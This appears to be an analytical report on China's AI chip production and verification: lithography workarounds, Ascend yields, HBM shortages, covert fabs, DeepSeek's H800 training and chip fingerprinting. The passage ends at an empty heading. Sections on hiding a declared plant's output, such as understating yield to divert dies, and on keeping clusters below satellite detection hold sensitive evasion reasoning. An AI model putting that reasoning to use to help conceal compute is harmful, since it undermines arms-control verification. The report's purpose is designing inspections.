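Chip production stops if any step is missing. Etching, for example, can't form a circuit unless the pattern has already been printed. A state can sometimes use an inferior substitute for what it lacks. China prints fine circuits by repeated exposure on older machines, and Huawei uses a type of memory better known from phones in half of this year's accelerators.

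### Printing fine circuits with older machines

The finest circuits normally require extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which ASML has never been allowed to sell to China. SMIC uses deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines of the immersion type, which keep a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. The smallest distance between neighboring lines in a single exposure is about

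2 × k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens handles, and k is about 0.28 at best in mass production. An immersion machine has a wavelength of 193 nanometers and an aperture of 1.35, so its lines can be about 80 nanometers apart. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers and can print lines less than 30 nanometers apart. A "7-nanometer" chip needs lines about 40 nanometers apart. (The 7 is a trade name and no longer measures any part of the chip.)

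SMIC can reach 40 nanometers by printing every second line, etching it, shifting the pattern and printing the lines in between. Each pass needs its own coating, exposure, etching and inspection. A layer that takes three passes occupies the lithography machine three times as long, so the same machines finish fewer wafers and each wafer costs more. The passes also have to line up to within a few nanometers, and each one can ruin dies. If a process adds 40 steps and each step leaves 99.5% of the dies intact, only 82% survive all 40.

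TrendForce (2025), a Taiwanese market research firm, cites a newspaper report that repeated exposure probably lowers the yield and efficiency of N+3, SMIC's most advanced process. Epoch AI puts N+3 at 113 million transistors per square millimeter, against 224 million for the TSMC process behind Nvidia's new Rubin chips. A SMIC die of the same size therefore fits about half as many transistors. Epoch AI expects SMIC to remain at this level or slightly above it until at least 2030.

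### Good dies per wafer

Yield is the share of a plant's chips that work. It falls as dies get larger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects land at random, with an average of D per unit of area, the chance that a die of area A has none is

yield = e^(−A × D)

Epoch AI illustrates this with a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimeters. If 70% of those chips work, D is about 0.26 defects per square centimeter. The same defect rate gives very different results for Huawei's last two generations of accelerators, each of which contains two dies:

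| | Ascend 910C (2025) | Ascend 950 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Area of one die | 665 mm² | 400 mm² |
| Dies that fit on a wafer | 80 | 143 |
| Yield | 18% | 35% |
| Good dies per wafer | 14 | 50 |
| Accelerators per wafer, before packaging losses | 7 | 25 |

Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose smaller dies for this reason, since the 950 depends much more on SMIC than the 910C did. An Ascend 950 is slower than a 910C, with about half the speed of an H100. But at this defect rate, a wafer of 950s supplies about 12 H100e, compared with about 5 for a wafer of 910Cs.

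The 70% figure is an assumption, and real yields for large dies may well be higher. Defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies untouched than if they were scattered randomly, and designers can switch off a faulty part of a die and sell the rest.

### Ascend production in 2026

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| Accelerators, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
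| Compute, 2026 | 880,000 H100e | 23 million H100e |

These are Epoch AI's median estimates. Huawei's share comes to less than 4% of Nvidia's compute, and to 6% at the extremes of Epoch's intervals. The Wall Street Journal has also reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends this year. Epoch divides them by the memory they use:

- 750,000 of the 950PR, with low-power memory instead of HBM
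- 430,000 of the older 910C, with the last of the stored foreign HBM
- 240,000 of the 950DT, with Chinese HBM
- 80,000 of the 950DT, with smuggled HBM

The supply of dies is a much smaller problem. At the yields above, and with a fifth of the packages failing, the 1.07 million Ascend 950s on this list need about 53,000 wafers. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity for 7-nanometer and finer chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. So SMIC could make a year's worth of Ascend 950 dies in about a month, or in about three months if the true yield were a third as high. Other customers want the same wafers, including Huawei's phone business and the AI chip designer Cambricon (Tom's Hardware, *Cambricon targets 500000 AI chips in 2026*), but SMIC's capacity still exceeds what the Ascend 950s need by a wide margin.

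HBM now limits production. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would have made only the 240,000 chips in the third group, or about 120,000 H100e, roughly half a percent of Nvidia's output. The low-power memory in the 950PR moves 1.6 terabytes a second, compared with 4 terabytes for the 950DT. Huawei intends the 950PR for reading users' prompts, which takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte fetched from memory. Training has a similar ratio of arithmetic to memory access, so a program that could get only 950PRs might still train models on them, at lower utilisation.

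### Chinese high-bandwidth memory

China's best hope for HBM is CXMT, its largest maker of DRAM, the ordinary working memory from which HBM is made. CXMT earned 10% of the world's DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, so it has plenty of production capacity it could convert to HBM. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making small quantities of HBM3E, an advanced type.

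Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter, who said that as little as 20% of CXMT's AI memory output was usable. Popa's *CXMT to start AI memory production* (2026) puts the usable share at 20 to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, and says CXMT expected to begin limited production by the end of December. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation.

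In a stack of chips, a small drop in the success rate for each layer greatly reduces the share of stacks that work. If each of eight layers is added successfully 95% of the time, 66% of the stacks work, compared with only 27% at 85% per layer. These numbers are illustrative, but the difference is close to the reported gap between the two companies, so CXMT might catch up quickly if it improved a few steps.

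It is unclear whether Huawei has the Chinese HBM that Epoch's estimate assumes. The 240,000 accelerators would require about 1.2 million stacks, allowing for packaging losses. Yet *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name without saying who made it. Some of that HBM may come from abroad. If the Chinese supply is delayed until 2027, Huawei's total for 2026 falls to about 760,000 H100e.

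The shortage has pushed up prices. Popa reports that HBM bought through unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price, and that Huawei and three other Chinese designers raised their accelerator prices by 20 to 50% in September. Ma (2026) reports in *China's chip push gains momentum*, an article in the state-run Global Times, that Huawei has moved its next accelerator, the Ascend 960DT, forward by three quarters to early 2027, but the earlier date does not increase the supply of memory.

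Epoch AI expects Chinese HBM to support around 1 million H100e a year by 2028. That is only about 1% of Nvidia's output, but a hidden program would need just 1% of China's annual total to fill a cluster of 10,000 H100e. Under an optimistic assumption about new memory plants, Chinese HBM could support 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030.

### China's own lithography machines

China has begun to produce immersion DUV machines for limited commercial use, according to *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026). Huawei finances several of the suppliers and has pushed SMIC to use their machines. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the most prominent model contains lenses that the German company Zeiss sells only to ASML. If so, the machine still depends on a foreign part that its builders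 cannot openly order or have repaired.

EUV is much further off. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a complete prototype with the help of former ASML engineers. The prototype produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) reports that Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, has since confirmed that China is developing the technology.

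In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a separate EUV light source that it said was 90% Chinese-made. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) puts the device three to five years from mass production. ASML's production machines have light sources of 250 watts or more. An exposure that takes one second at 250 watts would take about 17 seconds at 15 watts. Experts consulted for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China will have a viable machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, says China announced an earlier DUV machine with similar fanfare, but he has not heard of anyone using it in mass production. The experts' view deserves more weight because the start-up has investors to impress. However, a state that needed only a few thousand wafers could tolerate a machine far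 too slow for a business.

### Losing the toolmakers' engineers

Chipmaking machines need constant attention, so engineers from the companies that make them often work inside the customer's plant, where they replace worn parts, recalibrate the machines and trace defects to the step that caused them. Without these engineers, a plant can keep running, but its yield may gradually fall and broken machines may go unrepaired.

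In October 2022, the United States barred its citizens and companies from helping advanced Chinese chip plants without a licence. Within days, The Wall Street Journal reported that the American equipment makers Lam Research and KLA were withdrawing staff from YMTC, a Chinese maker of flash memory for data storage. The two companies had also reportedly stopped servicing YMTC's existing machines and paused the installation of new ones. In December the United States put YMTC on a trade blacklist, and early in 2023 YMTC reportedly laid off about a tenth of its workers.

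About a year after the engineers left, TechInsights found a consumer drive containing a new YMTC memory chip as advanced as any competitor's. YMTC's business took longer to recover, but Downing writes that it was booming by 2026.

The new chip does not prove that YMTC could do without its suppliers. YMTC may have made it on machines that American suppliers installed and tuned before they left, and some suppliers from other countries stayed. Flash memory also tolerates defects better than an accelerator does. Under an international agreement, every foreign toolmaker might withdraw on the same day, which would be a harder test than any Chinese plant has faced.

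Packaging is less exposed to the export controls, since Epoch AI finds that most of the machines for bonding dies together fall outside them. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading Dutch supplier of these machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. Those customers can presumably get repairs from Besi, but a secret plant could not ask for them.

### Whether a plant could be secret

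Koopmanschap and Barten argue that nobody can make frontier AI chips in a covert plant today, because the plant would have to be too large and complex to build unnoticed. They expect this to hold for some years. They propose that governments track every new chip and generally refuse permission to send chipmaking machines outside the monitored system.

They do not work out how small such a plant could be, but it would need to process few wafers. To make 10,000 H100e a year, a program would need about 20,000 working Ascend 950s. With the yields used above, that means 25,000 packages, 50,000 good dies and only 1,000 wafers, which SMIC could start in half a day. One immersion machine can expose more than 200 wafers an hour, so even if every wafer needed 100 exposures, the machine would be busy for only about three weeks of the year.

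Even a plant that made few chips would be large, because making an advanced chip takes hundreds of steps on dozens of kinds of machine, and the plant would need at least one of each. A line with no spares stops whenever a machine fails. The machines stand in clean rooms on floors that resist vibration, and they need ultrapure water, toxic gases and equipment to treat the exhaust. Imec, a Belgian research institute that develops new processes but does not mass-produce chips, has about 12,000 square meters of clean rooms.

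Power use is a weaker clue. A big commercial plant can draw 100 megawatts, but a minimal one would use much less and could look like an ordinary factory from outside.

Staff would be harder to conceal. A new plant starts with very low yields, and experienced engineers raise them by processing thousands of test wafers and studying what went wrong. At a 5% yield, the program above would need 7,000 wafers a year instead of 1,000. These engineers work at a few companies, where colleagues would notice if a hundred of them left at once. The Shenzhen EUV project reportedly gave recruits identity cards with false names. The secrecy evidently worked for a while, but the project became public before it had made a working chip, and foreign intelligence services may have known about it earlier.

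Imported machines are the easiest part of a hidden chip plant to trace. An immersion lithography machine is about the size of a bus and costs tens of millions of dollars. ASML normally installs and services it, so ASML knows where it went. This makes it hard for a country with no chip industry to hide a plant. It is easier for China, which already has many such machines in plants that make older chips and could move one or report it scrapped. ASML's records also won't include machines that China builds itself.

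Huawei may already be hiding its ownership of some plants. *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust* (2026) repeats claims that Huawei controls at least 11 plants through state-owned fronts, which Huawei denies. Patel and colleagues also describe Huawei building its own plants, not all of which are under export controls. But outsiders could see the buildings, and the dispute is over who owns them. An agreement that covered every advanced plant, regardless of owner, would not have to settle that question.

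Koopmanschap and Barten accept that their argument will weaken. If better algorithms allow a dangerous model to be trained with less compute, a violator will need fewer or simpler chips, and a covert plant will become feasible. They argue that the plant would still be easier to find than the data center using its chips, so the search for hidden data centers would fail first. That is probably right for a single year's output. But a small plant that ran undetected for five years could supply 50,000 H100e, and the violator could spread the chips over many sites too small for satellites to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest tracking chipmaking machines as well as chips. To work for long, this tracking would have to cover Chinese-made machines.

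### Hiding part of a declared plant's output

A state with a large legal chip industry would have little reason to build a secret plant, because it could take the chips from a declared one. A thousand wafers are 0.14% of what SMIC's advanced lines could process in a year.

Managers could also hide dies by understating the plant's yield. The 53,000 wafers for this year's Ascend 950s have room for about 7.6 million dies. If the true yield were 35.3% and managers reported 34.6%, the difference would be more than 50,000 good dies, enough for the whole program. No outside estimate of yield is accurate enough to reveal a difference that small.

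Inspectors inside the plant would have better methods. The number of dies on a wafer is fixed, so each one must be accounted for as either a good die or a reject. If the plant had to keep its rejects and broken wafers, managers would need 50,000 convincing fakes to cover the theft. Inspectors could retest a random sample of the rejects, and any that worked would expose the scheme. They could also compare the count with the machines' logs, though a state might falsify those.

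Memory is easier to watch than dies while it is scarce. The program's 25,000 packages would need 100,000 HBM stacks, about 8% of the supply Epoch assumes Huawei will get from Chinese plants in 2026. Customers short of memory would notice the loss. The program could avoid this problem by using the 950PR's low-power memory, which suppliers sell in huge quantities for phones. It could also wait until 2028, when 100,000 stacks will be a much smaller share of China's output.

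The remaining risk is that employees could expose a false yield figure. Engineers follow yield closely because their work depends on it, so anyone faking the figure would have to deceive them or involve them. Scher and Thiergart consider whistleblower programs and interviews likely to be effective, including for checking claims about chip production. Inspectors would have a list of employees to interview at a declared plant, but they would first have to find a secret one.

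## Weaker legal chips and modified gaming cards: DeepSeek's H800 cluster

A buyer that can't smuggle or make chips can still buy accelerators slow enough to be legal. The best-documented example is DeepSeek, which trained its language model DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had slowed down for China. DeepSeek released the model in December 2024, and in the company's own tests it performed about as well as the leading American models of the time.

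### What Nvidia removed

The H800 does AI arithmetic as fast as the H100, but its links to other chips in the same server are less than half as fast. Nvidia's later H20 keeps the H100's fast links and has slightly faster memory, but its arithmetic is 85% slower. The table compares them with the RTX 4090, a gaming card that some Chinese buyers use as a substitute.

| | H100 | H800 | H20 | RTX 4090 |
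|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic (trillion FLOP per second) | 989 | 989 | 148 | 165 |
| 8-bit arithmetic (trillion FLOP per second) | 1,979 | 1,979 | 296 | 330 |
| Memory (GB) | 80 | 80 | 96 | 24, or 48 if rebuilt |
| Memory speed (TB per second) | 3.35 | 3.35 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Links within a server, both directions (GB per second) | 900 | 400 | 900 | 64 |

The H100 figures are from SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*, and the H20 figures are from Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*.

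A buyer needs about 6.7 H20s to match the arithmetic throughput of one H100 (989 divided by 148). At Epoch's average price of $11,400 each, they would cost about $76,000, roughly three times as much as an H100, and draw nearly four times as much power.

The H20 is much better at running finished models. To produce each token, a chip reads the model's weights from memory but does only about two operations with each weight, so memory speed is the limit when the chip serves few users. SemiAnalysis found that one of Nvidia's chips for China, evidently the H20, ran language models over 20% faster than the H100, which is close to its 19% advantage in memory speed.

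With more users, the chip can read each weight once and apply it to all of their requests, so arithmetic speed becomes the limit. Based on the 8-bit figures in the table, the H20 would keep its lead up to about 44 simultaneous requests.

The H20 can also help with reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model produces many attempts at a problem and learns from the successful ones. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), written by DeepSeek's engineers, calls the speed of producing these attempts a critical bottleneck. A program with a few fast chips could use H20s for that work.

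### The training run in numbers

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that much of it consists of small sub-networks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The model has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion per token. Training takes about six operations per token for each weight in use, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weight. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the total was about

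6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is a third of the threshold in the European Union's AI Act. DeepSeek (2024) reports that the whole training run took 2.788 million GPU-hours, of which 2.664 million went to pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns from raw text. Pre-training took 54 days on 2,048 chips. Dividing the FLOP by the pre-training GPU-hours gives about 340 trillion FLOP per second for each chip, or 35% of its 16-bit peak.

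The rule of six operations leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones. Zhao and colleagues include it and get 250 billion FLOP per token, which makes the total 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They measured 385 trillion FLOP per second per chip, a utilisation of 39%. They also report that the cluster processed 273 billion tokens a day, which again gives 54 days. All these numbers come from DeepSeek, but they fit together well, and a company hiding its use of a much larger cluster would have had to falsify all of them consistently.

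A cluster of this size would be easy to overlook because, at about one kilowatt per chip including cooling, it needs only around 2 megawatts, a fifth of the smallest load that satellites reliably detect. The American rental rule of November 2026 might also miss such a training run, since a tenant with 760 H800s, just under the rule's threshold, could repeat the pre-training in about 146 days.

DeepSeek would have needed about 13,700 H20s to finish in the same 54 days. With 2,048 H20s, it would have taken about a year.

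### Working around the slow links

Slow links are a particular problem for a mixture-of-experts model because the experts are on different chips. DeepSeek spread them over eight servers with eight chips each, and every token's data had to travel to the chosen experts and back in nearly every layer. This took about as long as the calculation, so chips that waited for the data would have been idle about half the time.

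DeepSeek's engineers avoided most of the waiting with a scheduling method called DualPipe, which divides the work into small batches so that a chip can calculate with one batch while another batch's data are in transit. In each 19.9-second training step, scheduling gaps left the chips idle for only about 2 seconds. To achieve this, the engineers had to keep two copies of the model's weights in memory and use up to 20 of each chip's 132 processor cores to move data.

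DeepSeek also limited the number of servers that each token's data could go to. A chip could send about 160 gigabytes per second to others in its server, but only 40 to 50 to chips in other servers. Each token goes to eight of 256 experts, which could be on eight different servers, so DeepSeek made the model choose experts on at most four. The data cross the network once for each server, and the faster links inside then carry them to the right chips. This halves the worst-case traffic between servers, though it sometimes prevents the model from using the experts that suit a token best.

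Using 8-bit numbers for most of the arithmetic halved the data sent to the experts and could in theory double the speed of calculation. But an 8-bit number has only 256 possible values, so rounding errors can ruin a training run. If one number in a table is extremely large, scaling the whole table to fit it pushes the small numbers towards zero, so DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small groups.

The H800 also adds up 8-bit products imprecisely. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2%. DeepSeek's engineers fixed this by moving the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products. They also kept the most sensitive parts of the model in 16-bit or finer formats. When they tried the method on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit result.

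It is hard to know how much the slow links still reduced the run's speed. A utilisation of 39% is normal for a large run, but it is measured against the 16-bit peak, and most of the arithmetic used the faster 8-bit format. Against the 8-bit peak, utilisation was about 19%. Nobody has published the same run on H100s.

Even so, a limit on link speed did not prevent a Chinese company from training a leading model. The Commerce Department had abandoned that limit in October 2023, more than a year before DeepSeek-V3 came out. DeepSeek has also made the task easier for later developers by publishing much of its software, including DualPipe. A hidden program could use this software even if its own engineers could not have invented it.

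Efficient model design can also make up for some of a shortage of computing power. According to Zhao and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 needs about a tenth as many operations per token as Llama 3.1 405B, a model from the American company Meta that uses all its weights for every token.

### What the $5.6 million left out

DeepSeek estimated that the run cost $5.576 million, assuming a rent of $2 per GPU-hour. It says this excludes earlier research and experiments. The estimate also doesn't reflect the price of buying the hardware. At $30,000 to $50,000 each, 2,048 accelerators would cost $61 million to $102 million, on top of what DeepSeek's parent company, High-Flyer, had already spent on data centers. A hidden program starting from nothing would have to pay for failed experiments as well as the final run.

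DeepSeek also had help from Nvidia, which made the chips. In January 2026 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on China, wrote that documents from Nvidia showed "extensive technical assistance" to DeepSeek (Nellis, 2026, *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*). Moolenaar is a critic of chip sales to China, but it would be normal for Nvidia to support a customer using a product it had sold legally. DeepSeek-V3 is therefore good evidence that a developer can manage with weaker chips, but it doesn't show that a developer could do so without the manufacturer's help.

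The controls may have affected the cluster's size more than its speed. DeepSeek designed a network that could connect 16,384 chips, but installed just over 2,000 because of what Zhao and colleagues call "policy and regulatory constraints". McGuire notes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to compute as its biggest constraint.

McGuire also estimates that the compute used for the largest training runs has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. At that rate, a training run in December 2026 would need 18 times DeepSeek-V3's compute to be as close to the frontier as V3 was in 2024. That is about 36,000 H800s running for 54 days. Nvidia has discontinued the H800, so a developer could not buy them new.

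### From H800s to Blackwells

DeepSeek seems to have moved to better chips instead of adding H800s. The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* reported that the company was developing its next major model on several thousand Blackwells. In February 2026, a senior Trump administration official said the same, according to Arab News, and added that the chips were probably in a DeepSeek data center in Inner Mongolia, in northern China. The official would not say how the government knew this, and DeepSeek did not respond.

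In November came technical evidence that anyone can check. Before training, a developer fills a model with random numbers. The chip's processor cores share this job, so chips with different numbers of cores produce different patterns from the same starting settings. Traces of the pattern survive in the finished weights, which many Chinese companies publish. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* searched for the chip and settings that best reproduced those traces:

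| Model | Developer | Released in 2026 | Matching chip | Estimated number used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | April | B200 or B300 | 1,000–1,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | April | GB200 or GB300 | 2,000–2,500 |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | June | B200 or B300 | 500–600 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July | GB200 or GB300 | 2,000–3,000 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | Ant Group | October | GB200 or GB300 | 1,100–1,650 |

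All of these are Blackwell chips. The matches are far too strong to be accidental. In a search of about 6 trillion combinations, the best match expected by chance would be about 8 standard deviations above random variation. Every model in the table had a match at least 49 standard deviations above it. The method was also right for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

The chip counts are much less certain. Unemployment Labs calculated them from each model's size, the amount of training data and an assumed utilisation of 35%, and its estimate for Kimi K3 ranges from 1,000 to 8,000 chips. The fingerprint identifies only the chip that created the initial weights. A developer could in principle start a model on one machine and train it on another, though it would have little reason to.

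The fingerprint also does not show where the chips were. A Chinese company could have rented Blackwells in Malaysia without breaking American law at the time, but no Chinese company is known to have had a licence to import them. *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that, according to the American government, Moonshot both bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds.

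Other Chinese developers were still using older chips. The newest models that Unemployment Labs could read from Alibaba, Tencent, Zhipu, Xiaomi and StepFun carry the fingerprint of Nvidia's Hopper generation. The H800, H100 and H200 share that fingerprint, so these models may have been trained on legal H800s, smuggled H100s or rented H200s. They were probably not trained on H20s, which have only 78 cores according to Wccftech and should therefore leave a different fingerprint. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s before April 2025, and seem to have used them mainly to run models rather than train them.

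Old Hopper chips can stay useful for years. In *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?*, Khan, Burga and colleagues (2025) found that developers had used recent chip generations for leading models for an average of about four years. They also estimated that an H200 training cluster could match an American Blackwell cluster at about 50% higher cost.

The estimated clusters are small enough that inspectors could find them hard to detect. At roughly 2 kilowatts per Blackwell, including cooling, even 3,000 would draw only about 6 megawatts. Inspectors could use the fingerprint to check which chips a developer had used, but only if they could get the model's weights, which a developer running a hidden program would have no reason to publish.

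### Training on Ascend chips

By late 2026, Chinese developers had good evidence that Huawei's Ascend accelerators could run large models, but much less that they could train one from scratch. On September 30, DeepSeek released versions of its core software for Ascend. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that DeepSeek then published the code it uses to serve its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend chips.

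Training on Huawei's Ascend chips has gone less smoothly. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train its R2 model on Ascends, at the urging of the Chinese authorities, but could not complete a successful run even with Huawei's engineers in its office. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascends for running the model. The failure is relevant to a hidden program because DeepSeek had some of China's best engineers and Huawei's full support.

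Ascends may still be able to train large models. Huawei reported in 2025 that it had trained a 718-billion-weight version of its own Pangu model on about 6,000 Ascends, at 30% utilisation. Huawei had designed both the chips and the software, and had a strong incentive to keep trying until the run worked. The delivery company Meituan says it trained its LongCat-2.0 model entirely on "AI ASIC superpods", a phrase that suggests non-Nvidia chips from an unnamed maker. Unemployment Labs found no Nvidia fingerprint in the weights Meituan has released.

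In June 2026 the Shenzhen government announced that a team led by Huawei had post-trained a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion weights on 1,000 Ascend 910Cs. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reports that the team adjusted all the weights. This demands a lot of memory and networking, since the weights and the records needed to adjust them take up about 26 terabytes. But post-training, which refines a model that has already learned from raw text, can be a tiny part of the total computation. For DeepSeek-V3 it took 5,000 of the 2.788 million GPU-hours, not counting the work on R1, another DeepSeek model, which supplied examples of reasoning. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, describes Chinese chipmakers as still struggling with training.

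Part of the problem is that Ascend chips are slower in practice than on paper. A 910C's specifications give it about 77% of an H100's speed, but DeepSeek's researchers put its real performance at 60%, according to McGuire. A program using 910Cs would therefore need about 28% more of them than the specifications imply.

DeepSeek reportedly plans to try again, using Huawei's Ascend 950 as the main training hardware for its next model (Li 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*). Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2027 or 2028. They call Huawei's software mature but say Huawei needs a leading developer to prove that its chips can train models. If DeepSeek succeeds and publishes its code again, a later program could avoid much of the trial and error.

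### Rebuilt gaming cards

A gaming card is the cheapest substitute for an accelerator. Nvidia's RTX 4090, released in 2022 for about $1,600, does 16-bit arithmetic slightly faster than an H20. American controls have covered its sale to China since October 2023, so importing new cards is no more legal than importing H100s. But ordinary shops had already sold many cards by then, and nobody keeps a register of their owners.

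The card's 24 gigabytes of memory is too little for many language models. Chinese workshops move the GPU to a new circuit board with twice as much memory and fit a slimmer cooler so that several cards fit in one server. Sellers typically ask a few thousand dollars for a rebuilt card, while an H100 costs about $25,000.

The extra memory makes the card much more useful for running models. At 4 bits per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 35 gigabytes, which fits on a rebuilt card but not on an original one. Larger models can sit partly in the server's ordinary memory. Zhao and colleagues mention a roughly $10,000 server with a single consumer GPU that runs the complete DeepSeek-V3 at nearly 20 tokens per second, which is fast enough for one person to use.

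A developer can also use a rebuilt card to fine-tune a model, which means adjusting it with a small amount of extra training. One method is to freeze the original weights and train only a small set of added ones. In 2023, Dettmers and colleagues used this method to fine-tune a 65-billion-weight model on a single 48-gigabyte GPU.

For training a large model from scratch, however, a rebuilt card has room for only 3 billion weights, assuming 16 bytes of memory per weight. Holding a single copy of DeepSeek-V3 in training would take about 220 of these cards, compared with 134 H800s. To match the arithmetic speed of DeepSeek's whole cluster, a program would need about 12,300 cards.

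RTX 4090 cards would have trouble exchanging results. They lack Nvidia's fast links and communicate over PCIe, the general-purpose connection inside a computer, at about 32 gigabytes per second in each direction. Relative to the cards' arithmetic speed, this is not much worse than the H800's slowed links. But the same connection also has to carry traffic to other servers, and Nvidia's standard driver blocks direct transfers between the cards, so data have to go through the server's main memory. DeepSeek sent data once to each server and distributed them there, a method that depended on links inside the server being several times faster than the network outside.

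Zhao and colleagues warn that a single failed GPU can force a costly restart and that the risk rises in proportion to the size of the cluster. If each card failed once every five years on average, a cluster of 2,048 would have a failure about every 21 hours, and one of 12,300 about every three and a half hours. Rebuilt cards may well fail more often, since a workshop has removed and resoldered their most delicate parts. A faulty card can also make small calculation errors without stopping, which may damage the model before anyone notices.

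So a hidden program would probably get the most from gaming cards by giving them the same easily divided work that suits small rental accounts. If one card fails, the others can keep running, and the program can reserve its better accelerators for the main run. Gaming cards are also hard for inspectors to track. About 10,000 of them equal 1,700 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, but a register limited to data center accelerators would miss them, and one that included them would have to cover many ordinary gamers.

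## Networks and servers: Nvidia's NVL72 and Huawei's CloudMatrix 384

To build a cluster from gaming cards or H100s, a program also needs power, cooling, and the links and switches that connect the chips.

A cluster has two layers of connection. The inner layer joins the accelerators within a server or rack. Nvidia's version is NVLink, whose switch chips let any GPU in the group send data to any other at full speed. The outer layer joins the servers or racks through network cards and separate switches. It uses either InfiniBand, a type of supercomputer network for which Nvidia is now almost the only seller, or a fast form of Ethernet, the standard for ordinary data centers. Copper cables carry such fast signals only a few meters, so longer connections use optical fiber. A plug-in module called a transceiver at each end of the fiber converts electrical signals to light and back.

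### What moves over each layer

Developers split a large model across chips in several ways, each producing different traffic. Chips that share the calculation of a single layer have to combine partial results several times per layer. In a mixture-of-experts model, chips also send each token to its experts and back, which is why the H800's reduced links gave DeepSeek so much work. Both kinds of traffic are heavy and constant. Passing finished results from one group of layers to the next produces much less traffic. So does averaging the adjustments that separate copies of the model have learned, which happens once per training step.

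Suppose eight chips share every layer of a model the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. For each token, a chip does about 800 million operations per layer, which takes 2 microseconds at 400 trillion operations per second. It also sends about 115 kilobytes of partial results, which takes 0.25 microseconds over an H100's NVLink connections but 2.3 microseconds over a 400-gigabit network card. If the chip cannot calculate while it waits, it is idle 11% of the time with NVLink and 53% with the network card.

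The outer network is fast enough for the averaging. If 128 chips hold each copy of the model, each chip sends about 13 gigabytes, which takes a quarter of a second at 400 gigabits per second. A training step may last ten seconds, so the delay hardly matters. Over a 10-gigabit office connection, the exchange would add ten seconds to each step, and the chips would be idle half the time.

Developers often confine heavy traffic between chips to one server of eight chips, as Huawei's engineers explain in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). Nvidia and Huawei have both extended the fast network inside the server beyond it, so that many more chips can share a model layer or exchange tokens without waiting.

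### The other parts and who makes them

SemiAnalysis tracks more than 50 kinds of component in a single Nvidia rack. The table lists the main groups and roughly how many suppliers each has. The last column applies to sales from the United States to an ordinary Chinese company.

| Part | Suppliers | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Baseboard, which holds eight GPUs and their NVLink switches | Nvidia only | Yes, because it carries the GPUs |
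| Host processors, which load data and give the accelerators work | About five, including Intel, AMD and Huawei | Generally not |
| InfiniBand cards and switches | Nvidia, almost alone | Generally not |
| Ethernet cards and switches | Ten or more, including Broadcom, Cisco and Huawei | Generally not |
| Optical transceivers | A dozen or more, several of the largest Chinese | Generally not |
| Power supplies | Dozens | Generally not |
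| Liquid cooling | Dozens | Generally not |
| Solid-state storage | About six makers of flash memory, including China's YMTC | Generally not |

There are two large exceptions. Since October 2022, American rules have required a licence for almost any American part if the seller knows that the part will go into a Chinese supercomputer. Companies on the US trade blacklist, such as Huawei, also need licences for most American parts.

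A buyer who already has eight-GPU servers can thus get nearly everything else openly, often from Chinese companies. The main exception is InfiniBand, which Ethernet can replace with some extra engineering work.

### The two systems in numbers

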